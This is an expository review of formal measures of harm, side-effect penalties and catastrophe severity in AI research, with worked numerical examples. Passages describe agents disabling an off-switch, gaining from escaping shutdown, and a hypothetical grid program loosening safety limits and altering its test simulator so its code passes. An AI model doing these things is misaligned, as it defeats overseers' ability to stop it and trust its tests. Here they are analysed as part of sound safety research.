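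When the circumstances are uncertain, the simplest approach is to average the harm over them. Minimising this average can lead to different choices from maximising expected utility. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable, at a utility of 0.5, while surgery cures her completely in 99% of cases (utility 1) and kills her in 1% (utility 0). Surgery has the higher expected utility, 0.99 against 0.5. If the default is full health, surgery also has the lower expected harm, at most 0.01 against about 0.5 for the drug. But if she has grown used to her condition and the default is 0.5, the drug does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.005. Minimising harm then means turning down a 99% chance of a cure. Beckers and colleagues see this as reasonable caution when a good enough result is guaranteed. Whether it is reasonable depends largely on how good that result is, because the harm measure doesn't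 count any benefit above the default.

### Adding up harm to many people

With several people, one can add up the expected harm to each. This counts a unit of harm the same no matter who suffers it, and it has consequences that many people reject.

Suppose a premature death is a harm of 1,000,000 and a moderate headache is a harm of 1. Five million headaches then add up to 5,000,000, as much as five deaths. Assigning a larger harm to death only raises the number of headaches needed to equal it. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued in 1998 that headaches can outweigh a death, so not everyone regards this result as a fault.

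The sum also doesn't depend on who is harmed. Suppose two policies each do 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The total is 1,000 for both, even if one harms people chosen at random and the other always harms the same poor minority.

Beckers and colleagues deal with the minority by adding a penalty. The evaluator lists in advance the groups that need protection. If the average harm to any of them is more than a set margin above the average for everyone, the evaluator adds a fixed penalty to the policy's total. With a margin of 0.1 and a penalty of 500, the random policy still scores 1,000, since everybody has an expected harm of 0.01. The other policy scores 1,500, because the average harm in the minority is 1.

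The penalty has several drawbacks. It cannot protect a group that nobody listed. It jumps from zero to its full size as soon as a policy crosses the margin. The theory also doesn't specify how large the margin or the penalty should be. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a single person could count as a group, which would explain why one death seems worse than many headaches. But if the penalty is fixed, enough extra headaches will still outweigh the death.

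### Weighting the probabilities

*Probability weighting* uses a function w to turn the real probability p into the one people act on, w(p). Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, start from the finding in behavioural economics that people tend to act as though small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. If each person i has a probability pᵢ of suffering one unit of harm, the weighted total is the sum of w(pᵢ), not the sum of pᵢ.

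Heidari and colleagues imagine one unit of harm that must fall on someone in a group of 100 people. The table uses economist Drazen Prelec's standard weighting function, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65), with the exponent chosen for illustration.

| Who bears the risk | Expected harm | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|
| One person, for certain | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two people, by the toss of a coin | 1 | 0.91 |
| Three people, with equal chances | 1 | 1.04 |
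| All 100 people, by lottery | 1 | 6.73 |

The coin toss comes out best, since it avoids a certain victim without making everyone worry. Heidari and colleagues see the same pattern in the American military draft. Men once spent the years from 18 to 26 not knowing whether they would have to serve. A later system called up 20-year-olds first, which concentrated the risk without changing the size of the army.

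They stress that they are explaining preferences, not recommending them. The last column is hard to defend as a measure of harm, because it rates an equal lottery as nearly seven times as bad as singling out one person, though exactly one person suffers in both cases.

Beckers and colleagues use weighting more freely, because people sometimes ignore small risks instead of exaggerating them. In one example, a manufacturer chooses a speed for its driverless cars. At the speed limit, one trip in a million ends in death, and at 80% of the limit, one in two million does. A quick safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, yet most people prefer to drive at the limit. If the weighting function w treats a chance of one in two million as zero, the harm at the limit falls to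 0 and the preference makes sense.

This weighting makes sense as psychology, but over ten million trips the faster cars kill about ten people and the slower ones about five, and a regulator who used it would count the extra deaths as nothing. Beckers and colleagues suggest that neglecting such risks may partly reflect a considered view, since people accept more danger from activities they regard as part of normal life. They leave policymakers to decide how far to follow public perceptions.

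The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the circumstances, because their formula weights the probability of each set separately. With Prelec's function, a single circumstance with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of about 0.07. If the evaluator splits it into ten equally likely versions that differ only in some irrelevant detail, the weights add up to about 0.30, and the measured harm more than quadruples. Rank-dependent theories, which economists had worked out by the early 1990s, avoid this by ranking the outcomes and weighting the chance of doing at least as badly as each.

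### Where the two accounts disagree

In a variation on the golf club story, Alice could give Bob a set of clubs but doesn't have to. Unknown to her, Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare to if he were holding a club. Alice keeps the clubs, and Eve robs him. Let Bob's utility be 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if she doesn't and he has no clubs, and 1 if she doesn't and he has them.

For Richens and colleagues, the default action is to keep the clubs. Alice did that, so her counterfactual harm is zero, and she merely failed to help. For Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is 0.5, because Bob could expect not to be robbed. His utility would have been 1 if Alice had given him the clubs, so by keeping them she caused a harm of min(0.5, 1) − 0 = 0.5. Beckers and colleagues reply that causing someone to lack golf clubs is different from causing a robbery, and that harm does not imply blame, since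 a forest fire can harm people too. Richens and colleagues want a measure that reflects what Alice owed Bob, and for that purpose zero is the better answer.

Beckers and colleagues give their own counterexample, in which a doctor prescribes the standard drug and a rare allergic reaction leaves the patient far worse off than her illness would have. If prescribing the drug is the default action, the doctor's harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues reply that this zero only compares the drug with itself, and that to find out whether the drug harmed her, one should compare it with no treatment.

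The choice also affects the two treatments from the start of this report. Beckers and colleagues take a cure as the default, given that such effective treatments exist, and compare every option with every other:

| | Survival rate | Counterfactual harm | Harm on the causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

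The 46% figure follows from their definition and the independent factors used earlier. Half of all patients die without treatment, and one treatment or the other would have saved 92% of those. Treatment 2 harms 20% of patients instead of 10% because of preemption. Half of the patients who die of the allergy would have died of the disease, but the allergy killed them first.

Beckers and colleagues object to the zero in the top row because it implies that a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody. They conclude that counterfactual harm favours no treatment over treatment 2, which is true for a doctor who only minimises harm. Richens and colleagues, however, subtract λ times the harm from expected utility, so treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5. Their doctor would withhold treatment 2 only if λ were above 3, and would then let 30 more patients in every hundred die to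 avoid killing ten.

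## Choosing the baseline policy

Both accounts of harm need a reference point, but neither specifies one. Suppose an agent's policy cures 60% of patients, while 20% would recover with no treatment, 50% under their doctor's usual practice, and 70% under standard care. As before, a cure has utility 1 and any other result has utility 0.

| Baseline | Cured under it | Value shortfall | Counterfactual harm if results are independent | Possible range of counterfactual harm |
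|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 20% | −0.40 | 0.08 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Doctor's usual practice | 50% | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.40 |
| Standard care | 70% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |

On average, the policy does harm only if the baseline is standard care.

The baseline only sets the zero point of the value shortfall. Changing the baseline from no treatment to standard care adds 0.5 to every policy's shortfall, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Under counterfactual harm, the ranking can change with the baseline. For the disease with two treatments, the table gives the share of patients who die under the policy in each row but would have lived under the baseline in each column.

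| Policy | Baseline: no treatment | Baseline: treatment 1 | Baseline: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

Both treatments save 80% of patients, so if one is the baseline, an agent with any aversion to harm will choose it.

There are at least six candidates for the baseline:

- *the starting state*, meaning the world as it was when the agent began;
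- *never acting*, or what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start;
- *inaction from now on*, or what would happen if the agent did nothing at this step, given what it has already done;
- *the user alone*, or what the person the agent works for would have done without it;
- *accepted practice*, such as standard medical care;
- *duty*, or what someone in the agent's position owes the person affected.

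### Penalties for side effects

AI researchers have compared the starting state with the two kinds of inaction in some detail. They want an artificial agent to finish its task without needless *side effects*, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. The agents in question learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty at every step, so that the agent receives

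reward − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline state at the same moment, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Their distance measure, *relative reachability*, measures what the agent can no longer bring about. Let R(s; z) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state z, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The distance d(s; s′) between the current state s and the baseline state s′ is the average of (R(s′; z) − R(s; z))₊ over all states z, where negative differences count as zero. For example, three vases, each intact or broken, have eight possible states. If R ignores how long it takes to reach a state, an agent with three intact vases can reach all eight. After breaking one vase it can reach only four, so d is 0.5, and after breaking two it can reach only two, so d is 0.75. A cruder measure that considers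 only whether the agent can return to the baseline state gives a distance of 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger distance for a hundred broken vases than for one, but still less than twice as large. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this to *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent a list of extra goals that it doesn't have to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The penalty for a is the sum over all the goals of

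|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

which the agent scales to its situation and multiplies by a weight. In simple grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals worked, apparently because an action that affects one goal tends to affect many. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, since an agent that escapes being switched off gains ability to pursue its goals.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method and adjusts the weight while the agent runs to limit how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. The designer still has to choose the baseline action.

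These penalties measure changes in what the agent can do, whereas harm is a loss of someone's welfare, but the choice of baseline causes similar problems for both.

### The starting state and never acting

Using the starting state as the baseline assumes that the world was well arranged when the agent began and treats every later change as the agent's doing. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns a reward for reaching a certain square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the best performance and 0 means that the agent takes the sushi. With the starting state as the baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both lowered the score to 0, because the agent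 learned to stop the customer from eating.

With this baseline, the measure would count mere change as harm. For example, it would count a fall in the market as harm done by Alice's assistant.

If the baseline policy is to never act, the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own good work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent has 20 steps and earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt.

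To simplify the penalty, suppose the agent loses a point for each step at which the vase is broken in one case and intact in the other, comparing what happens with the baseline. In the baseline, nobody touches the vase and it breaks at step 4. If the agent takes the vase off the belt at step 1 and leaves it off, the vase's condition differs from the baseline at all 17 steps from step 4 to step 20, so the agent scores 50 − 17 = 33. If the agent puts the vase back at step 2, the vase breaks at step 6. Its condition then differs only at steps 4 and 5, so the agent scores 48.

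This is called *offsetting*, and several of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline produced it. Penalties that counted only irreversible losses did not, because the agent can always put the vase back, so taking it off incurred no penalty to offset.

Rescuing the vase also has no effect on a measure of harm, because the measure includes only losses. But putting the vase back doesn't count as harm either, since the vase would have broken anyway. By the same reasoning, a passer-by who pulls a drowning man out of a river and then throws him back in does no harm.

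### Inaction from now on

Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays intact in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. This baseline takes the agent's earlier actions as given and accounts for other people's responses to them.

The simplest version misses delayed effects. When the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks only later, while the agent is doing nothing, which is the baseline policy. Turner and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which an agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the switch. Suppose its only extra goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step, with each later step counting 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, while doing nothing now is worth 249 because the agent could still disable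 the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of 250.

The remedy is to make two forecasts. One predicts what will happen if the agent takes the action and then does nothing further, and the other what will happen if it does nothing at all. In the vase example, let each action cost a point for every future step at which the forecasts differ. The scores are then:

| | Starting state | Never acting | Inaction from now on, no forecasts | Inaction from now on, with forecasts |
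|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does nothing | −17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off and leaves it | 50 | 33 | 50 | 33 |
| Takes the vase off and puts it back | 35 | 48 | 50 | 18 |

In the last column, the rescue costs 17 points and putting the vase back costs another 15.

Forecasts create a problem of their own. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an example from a later paper by Krakovna and colleagues, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The steps are as follows:

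1. The agent opens the door. The forecast assumes that it will then do nothing, so the vase breaks in the forecast and the agent pays for it.
2. With the door open, the broken vase becomes part of the baseline. If the agent walks away, it pays nothing more.
3. If the agent closes the door, it gets no refund. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, it even pays again, because closing the door saves the vase.

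If the baseline is never acting, the agent is penalized for the vase only if it leaves the door open. The same thing happens with a car that accelerates towards a pedestrian crossing. If the baseline is inaction from now on, the car is penalized as it accelerates, because it would hit the pedestrian if it did nothing more, and it then has no further reason to brake.

Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting desirable when it undoes something the agent did only as a means, such as opening the door, and undesirable when it undoes the purpose of the task, such as saving the vase. A baseline of never acting allows both kinds, while a baseline of inaction from now on allows neither.

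In a later paper, Krakovna and colleagues propose using never acting as the baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done. If the agent earns 2.5 points for each step the vase is off the belt, instead of 50 points once, leaving it off still scores 33, but putting it back scores only 0.5. Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects that come after the task is done. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that goes on earning rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off.

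An evaluator can measure harm by comparing whole policies or single steps. If the evaluator compares the whole policy with never acting, neither the agent that closes the door nor the agent that puts the vase back has done harm. If the evaluator compares step by step, using forecasts, both have done harm. Most people would want to clear the first agent and blame the second. To do that, the evaluator has to decide that the owner is entitled to keep the vase once the agent has saved it, which neither baseline implies.

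### What counts as doing nothing

Doing nothing can be a dangerous baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. A baseline in which the agent never acts is no safer if the agent took over from a human while the car was moving. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road an agent could spill coffee all over the car without penalty, because the baseline outcome is a crash. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but such defaults are difficult to define for every task. A measure of harm has the same problem, since almost nothing the agent does counts as harmful when the baseline is disastrous.

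Having an idle agent is also different from having no agent. Lindner and colleagues note that the inaction baseline Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 was a world where nobody ever deploys the agent, whereas later work assumes that the agent is present but idle. If a hospital's scan-reading program is idle, nobody may read the scans, but a radiologist would read them if the hospital had never bought the program. The expected utility without any agent, called the *baseline value*, is also one end of a scale for the severity of catastrophes.

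"No treatment" can be just as unclear a baseline. Richens and colleagues imagine a badly designed trial in which untreated patients receive extra care. Comparing treated patients with them understates the treatment's own effect, so the evaluator has to decide whether the extra care belongs in the baseline.

Another difficulty is that small actions can have large, unpredictable effects, for example on the weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such cases a strong penalty stops the agent from doing anything, while a weak one may allow serious side effects. The same objection applies to counterfactual harm. If an agent's slightest movement changes who has an accident next month, some people will be worse off than under the baseline purely by chance. Per-world harm averages over such accidents before it counts losses, so it largely avoids this problem.

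### The user alone and accepted practice

For an assistant, a natural baseline is what its user would have done without it. Richens and colleagues use this baseline for Alice's investment. Alice would have invested her $80 anyway, so investing it is harmless by definition. If returns are normally distributed, as the paper assumes, cancelling the investment has an expected counterfactual harm of about $51. But if Alice would have kept the $80 in cash, investing it for her has an expected harm of about $31, even though it gains her $20 on average.

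This baseline takes the user's abilities and intentions as given. If she is bad with money, even a poor assistant will look harmless. If she would have robbed someone anyway, an assistant that helps her may count as doing the victim no harm. The user's policy can be used to limit an agent's actions as well as to measure their harm.

Accepted practice sets a standard that doesn't depend on one person's ability. Richens and colleagues consider it the natural comparison for judging whether a medical decision was negligent. Using it as the baseline assumes that the practice is good enough, and the practice varies from place to place. Beckers and colleagues, whose default is a level of utility rather than a policy, say that leaving no tip harms an American waiter, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a European country where tips aren't customary. They also think that practice between two people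 can matter, so a professional golfer who has bought his caddie a set of clubs every season may harm him by stopping, even though nobody is normally entitled to free clubs.

### Omissions and duty

The default action has zero counterfactual harm by definition, so an omission can do harm only if the baseline includes an action. The baseline usually includes one because someone had a duty to act. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for a set of clubs. The default is that she hands them over, so if she doesn't, the harm is the full value of the clubs to Bob.

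The same reasoning applies to a doctor who should give treatment 1 but gives nothing. Half of untreated patients die, and 60% of those would have lived with treatment 1, so the expected harm is 0.3. But duty often sets a minimum without specifying a policy. If the guidelines allowed either treatment, the expected harm could be 0.3 or 0.4, depending on which one the doctor would have chosen.

A duty can also concern how someone acts. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast-moving river. Veronica has not harmed Betty if the baseline is no rescue, but she has if the baseline is a careful rescue. We can determine from the facts whether a careful rescue was possible, but not whether Betty was entitled to expect one.

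Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default action to whoever is asking about harm, and observe that the question often implies it. Someone who asks whether a drug is harmful usually means harmful compared with no treatment, while someone who asks whether a doctor's neglect was harmful means compared with proper care. Beckers and colleagues likewise say that people may disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain because they have different defaults.

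### A missed tumour

Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an AI system to examine brain scans and decide whether to recommend surgery. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but it sometimes overlooks an operable tumour. One patient dies after it overlooks hers. Her family and the hospital agree that a doctor would probably have found the tumour and that she would probably have lived. The family says the system harmed her. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so her death should be compared only with what could have happened under that policy.

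To put numbers on this, suppose that doctors find 80% of operable tumours and the system finds 90%. Assume that their mistakes are independent, that patients live only if someone finds the tumour, and that false alarms cost nothing. For every 1,000 patients with an operable tumour:

| Baseline | Survive under the baseline | Survive with the system | Die with the system but would have lived under the baseline |
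|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor reads the scan | 800 | 900 | 80 |
| The system reads the scan | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Both read the scan | 980 | 900 | 80 |

The hospital's baseline is the policy it is defending, so no patient could count as harmed, however badly the system performed. The hospital would have a better defence if it accepted the family's baseline and pointed out that the system saves 180 patients whom doctors would have missed and loses 80 whom doctors would have saved. The value shortfall is then −0.1, while the counterfactual harm is 0.08. The family and the hospital would then agree about what would have happened, but disagree about whether saving other patients can offset this patient's death.

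That defence fails if the hospital could reasonably have had a doctor check the scans as well. Compared with that policy, the same 80 patients die but no extra patients survive, so the value shortfall and the counterfactual harm are both 0.08. Whether the hospital should have paid for a second reading depends on the cost and on what patients are entitled to expect.

### Whether the measure is circular

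If an evaluator has to decide what an agent should have done before measuring harm, the result depends on that decision and on what would have happened if the agent had acted that way. Knowing that a doctor should have given treatment 1 doesn't tell the evaluator that 60% of the patients who died would have lived, because that depends on how the disease and the treatment work. The objection that the result only restates the evaluator's decision is strongest when the baseline is duty. If Alice's failure to hand over the clubs counts as harm only because she owed them to Bob, nobody can cite the harm as evidence that she owed them.

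The objection is weaker when the baseline is what the user would have done, or what would have happened without the agent. Either baseline is a matter of fact, even if choosing it is a value judgement. Richens and colleagues insist that they use the default action only as a basis for comparison, like the baseline used to measure a treatment's effect, and are not claiming that it is morally preferable. Beckers and colleagues similarly say that people can use their model to see what they disagree about in a dispute over harm, but not to settle it.

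Stating the baseline explicitly doesn't stop anyone from choosing a convenient one. A company can compare its product with doing nothing, while its critics compare it with the best alternative. Using the largest harm found under any baseline would avoid the choice, but it would bring back the comparison with the best option for each patient, which Richens and colleagues reject. It is more useful to calculate the harm under several baselines and see which conclusions hold under all of them. Treatment 1 does no more harm than leaving patients untreated, whether the baseline is no treatment, treatment 1 or treatment 2. But treatment 2 does less harm than treatment 1 only if treatment 2 is itself the baseline, so anyone who prefers it because it does less harm has to defend that baseline.

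## Measuring severity: from a small loss to a catastrophe

A baseline separates better results from worse ones but doesn't show how much worse they are. A robot that breaks a vase and a robot that ruins a city both leave people below it. The size of the shortfall in utility doesn't measure severity on its own, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 turns a shortfall of 0.1 into 100 without changing the ranking of policies. Temperature scales set their unit by fixing two points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. A scale of harm also needs a second point, well below the baseline.

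In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a definition for studying artificial agents that pursue a goal slightly different from the one their designers intended. They find the usual reference points unsuitable for this purpose.

### The best, the worst and the random

Most theoretical work on learning agents uses regret, which is how far the agent's result falls short of the best possible one. But an agent can have high regret and still leave everyone better off than before. Some researchers divide regret by the distance between the best and worst possible results. Suppose the best possible value is 20 and the worst is −100, while people would have 8 without the agent and 0 if they lost everything they value. The divided regret is then 0.10 without the agent and 0.17 after the loss, so losing everything appears only slightly worse than having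 no agent.

The worst possible value is so low because only a capable agent trying to make people miserable would bring it about. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with agents that do damage as a by-product. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but much less so than if the people had set out to torture them.

A third candidate is the result of choosing actions at random. Mnih and colleagues used it in 2015 to score programs that play video games, with 0 for random play and 1 for a human player. But how much damage random actions do depends on the setting. An agent acting at random would change almost nothing in Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks, but it might kill people in the control room of a chemical plant.

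### Baseline value and orthogonal value

The scale that Marklund and colleagues propose runs between two values:

- *baseline value*, B, is the expected utility if nobody deploys the agent and the world carries on from its present state;
- *orthogonal value*, O, is the expected utility of a very simple course of events that carries no information about what people want.

If V is the expected utility with the agent, its performance is catastrophic to degree η, for η between 0 and 1, when

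V ≤ η × O + (1 − η) × B.

Performance that meets this condition for one η also meets it for every smaller η, so it is convenient to report the largest, (B − V) / (B − O). This is the fraction of the distance from baseline value to orthogonal value that the agent has covered, and it does not depend on the unit of utility. If that distance equals the value of a million vases, breaking one vase has a degree of one in a million.

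These averages use the designer's probabilities, which cover her preferences as well as the facts because she hasn't yet worked out how to write down exactly what she wants. The course of events that defines orthogonal value has to be statistically independent of those preferences. Leaving the world as it is doesn't meet this requirement, because its present state carries a lot of information about what people want. People have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, and evolution has adapted them to what was already there, for example by making them need the oxygen in the air.

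Independence alone would still allow a fixed plan for a pleasant city, because the plan stays the same whatever the designer turns out to prefer. Marklund and colleagues therefore also require the *simplest distribution*, which is the one with the shortest computer program. The program takes the history of the world so far and a possible next state, and returns the probability of that state. Picking every state uniformly at random is very simple, and so is keeping the world forever in one state that is easy to describe, such as empty space. A plan for a city needs a much longer program.

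### A worked example on a grid

To show how the two values work, Marklund and colleagues use a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose opposite edges join up. The state of the world is a position on the grid. One square, chosen at random, is the best place to be, and another is the worst. Each step earns a reward of

exp(−d₊² / 50) − exp(−d₋² / 50),

where d₊ and d₋ are the distances in steps to the best and worst squares. The reward is close to 1 at the best square, close to −1 at the worst, and close to 0 far from both. Each later step counts 10% less than the one before.

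Past human effort has brought the state close to the best square, usually within about ten steps. If nobody deploys an agent, people keep improving the state, which moves one square closer at each step with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is.

The average reward at the starting position is about 0.41. Receiving that reward forever is worth 0.41 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.1, and the improvements people can expect to make add 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position unrelated to either special square is on average as close to one as to the other.

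| What happens | Value | Degree of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody deploys an agent | 7.8 | 0 |
| The state stays where it started | 4.1 | 0.47 |
| Half of baseline value is lost | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| The state has nothing to do with what people want | 0 | 1 |

The second row describes an agent that always chooses to stay put. In this model the agent, instead of people, changes the state, so an idle agent stops all progress. Nothing gets worse than it was at the start, but the outcome counts as almost halfway to a complete catastrophe. Anyone who thinks stagnation is less serious than destruction could use the starting state as the baseline. B would then be 4.1, and a value of 3.9 would have a degree of only 0.05.

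### Why a simple world should hold little that people value

Few people would call any path across a grid a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft to argue that falling to orthogonal value would be catastrophic in the ordinary sense. They imagine a world of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, each containing one of 440 kinds of block. A player has spent a long time building a city there and is considering deploying an agent to help. One possible city is the one the player wants most. In another, every building looks like a giant spider, and the player detests it, perhaps because of a fear of spiders.

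A state picked uniformly at random would be a jumble of blocks. It would almost certainly contain no house or park, so the player would have lost nearly everything compared with the city. It would almost certainly contain no spider buildings either, which would make it far better than the worst case.

The orthogonal course of events might follow a distribution other than the uniform one, but only if its program is at least as short. In Python, the uniform distribution takes 12 symbols, not counting the opening and closing code that every such program shares. Marklund and colleagues, who call this argument informal, think it very unlikely that anyone could describe a desirable building or a spider building in 12 symbols or fewer.

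An appendix contains a related proof. Let C(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces an outcome x, and C(p) the length of the shortest program for a distribution p. If programs use K different symbols, the probability of x under p is at most

K^−(C(x) − C(p) − 2 log C(p) − c),

where the logarithm is to base K and c is a constant. Each extra symbol needed to describe an outcome divides this limit by K, so a simple distribution can't put much probability on any one very complicated outcome.

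However, there may be an enormous number of desirable cities, and together they could have a substantial probability even if each has very little. A second result limits the combined probability of a set of outcomes if only a tiny share of the programs of any length produce an outcome in the set. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for the things people value. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether there is a fundamental reason why very simple states are unlikely to be desirable.

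The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the player's ideal city. Keeping that city for ever would then have a very short program, and orthogonal value could be the highest value possible. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and expect every commonly used language to lead to the same conclusion as Python. This seems right, but they have to specify a Python that cannot import packages, since a package could contain a ready-made city. The choice of language can matter for programs as short as these, which have 12 symbols. Computer scientists often treat it as harmless because switching changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may be thousands of symbols.

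### An earlier definition

In an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy used a different pair of reference values. They imagine a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, a program whose settings are still random. The robot will probably fall over and lie there, doing neither good nor harm. They define *contemporary value* as the best expected result of any policy chosen without information about the world or about what the designer wants.

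Now suppose the robot is extremely capable, but a random neural network decides which camera images count as success. The robot would do everything it could to produce those images, and the world might become unrecognizable. *Primordial value* is the best expected result of perfectly pursuing a goal that somebody chose without any such information. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when its value falls below a threshold, which the evaluator sets between primordial and contemporary value. They use these definitions in a theorem about when pursuing an imperfect goal leads to catastrophe.

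They illustrate the difference with a program that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid continues under human management, and if it acts at random, engineers are unlikely to accept its changes. Suppose instead that the designers reward it for reducing the number of power cuts and for passing tests on a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable program could therefore loosen the limits and alter the simulator so that its code still passed, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

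In the later paper, Marklund and colleagues reject the idea behind primordial value because it makes the definition depend on facts that are far from obvious. An evaluator can't locate the bottom of the scale without first knowing what a supremely capable agent with an arbitrary goal would do to the world, which is much of what the theory is supposed to find out. If such agents turned out to be harmless, primordial value would be close to contemporary value, and the scale would have almost no range. Orthogonal value avoids this because its definition doesn't refer to an agent.

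### When there is little to lose

The degree of catastrophe makes sense only if baseline value is above orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic cases and call the exceptions contrived. One such exception is a grid where people start near the worst square and their efforts tend to make things worse. But an agent might well start work in a famine or a prison camp, where baseline value for the people there could be lower than the value of an empty world.

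Suppose the baseline value is −4 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that raises the value to −1 does a lot of good. Yet −1 is below η × 0 + (1 − η) × (−4) whenever η is above 0.75, so the formula classes the improvement as a severe catastrophe. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the baseline or the orthogonal value is higher before using the formula.

A small gap causes a milder version of the same problem. If a Minecraft player has built a single hut in an otherwise empty world, an agent that knocks it down destroys almost everything that lifted the baseline above a random jumble. Its degree of catastrophe is close to 1, the same as for an agent that flattens a city in a world that has one. An evaluator whose model covers only a room and the vase in it could rate breaking the vase a complete catastrophe. The degree measures the share of the value at stake that is lost, so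 it can be used to compare two agents only if about the same amount of value is at stake in their worlds.

The scale also has a maximum of 1. An agent that fills the world with spider buildings does worse than orthogonal value, but it gets the same degree as one that leaves a jumble of blocks. An evaluator can remove this limit by reporting the ratio (B − V) / (B − O) even when it is above 1.

### Averages that hide rare ruin

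The agent's performance and both reference values are averages. Suppose the baseline value is 7.8, as in the grid, and an agent yields 9 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Its average is 8.1, so the definition classes it as beneficial, even though one time in ten it reduces the value to 0, the orthogonal value. The table compares this agent with three others.

| Value with the agent | Average | Degree of catastrophe | Chance of 3.9 or less |
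|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 for certain | 8.1 | None | 0 |
| 9 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 8.1 | None | 10% |
| 7.02 for certain | 7.02 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 7.8 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 7.02 | 0.1 | 10% |

Per-world harm reveals some losses that the average hides. If the agent that yields 9 or 0 has a sound goal in some worlds and a faulty one in others, its gains where the goal is sound no longer cancel its losses where the goal is faulty. With a baseline value of 7.8 in every world, its per-world harm is 0.1 × 7.8 = 0.78. But an agent that yields 7.02 for certain has the same per-world harm, so this measure doesn't distinguish a small certain loss from a small chance of ruin either.

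Averaging over time can also hide a disaster that arrives late, if later steps are steeply discounted. Suppose an agent on the grid matches the baseline for 20 steps and then reduces the reward to 0 permanently. By then the state would nearly always have reached the best square, where the average reward is about 0.96. The discounted loss from step 21 onwards is only about 1.2, and the degree of catastrophe is 0.15.

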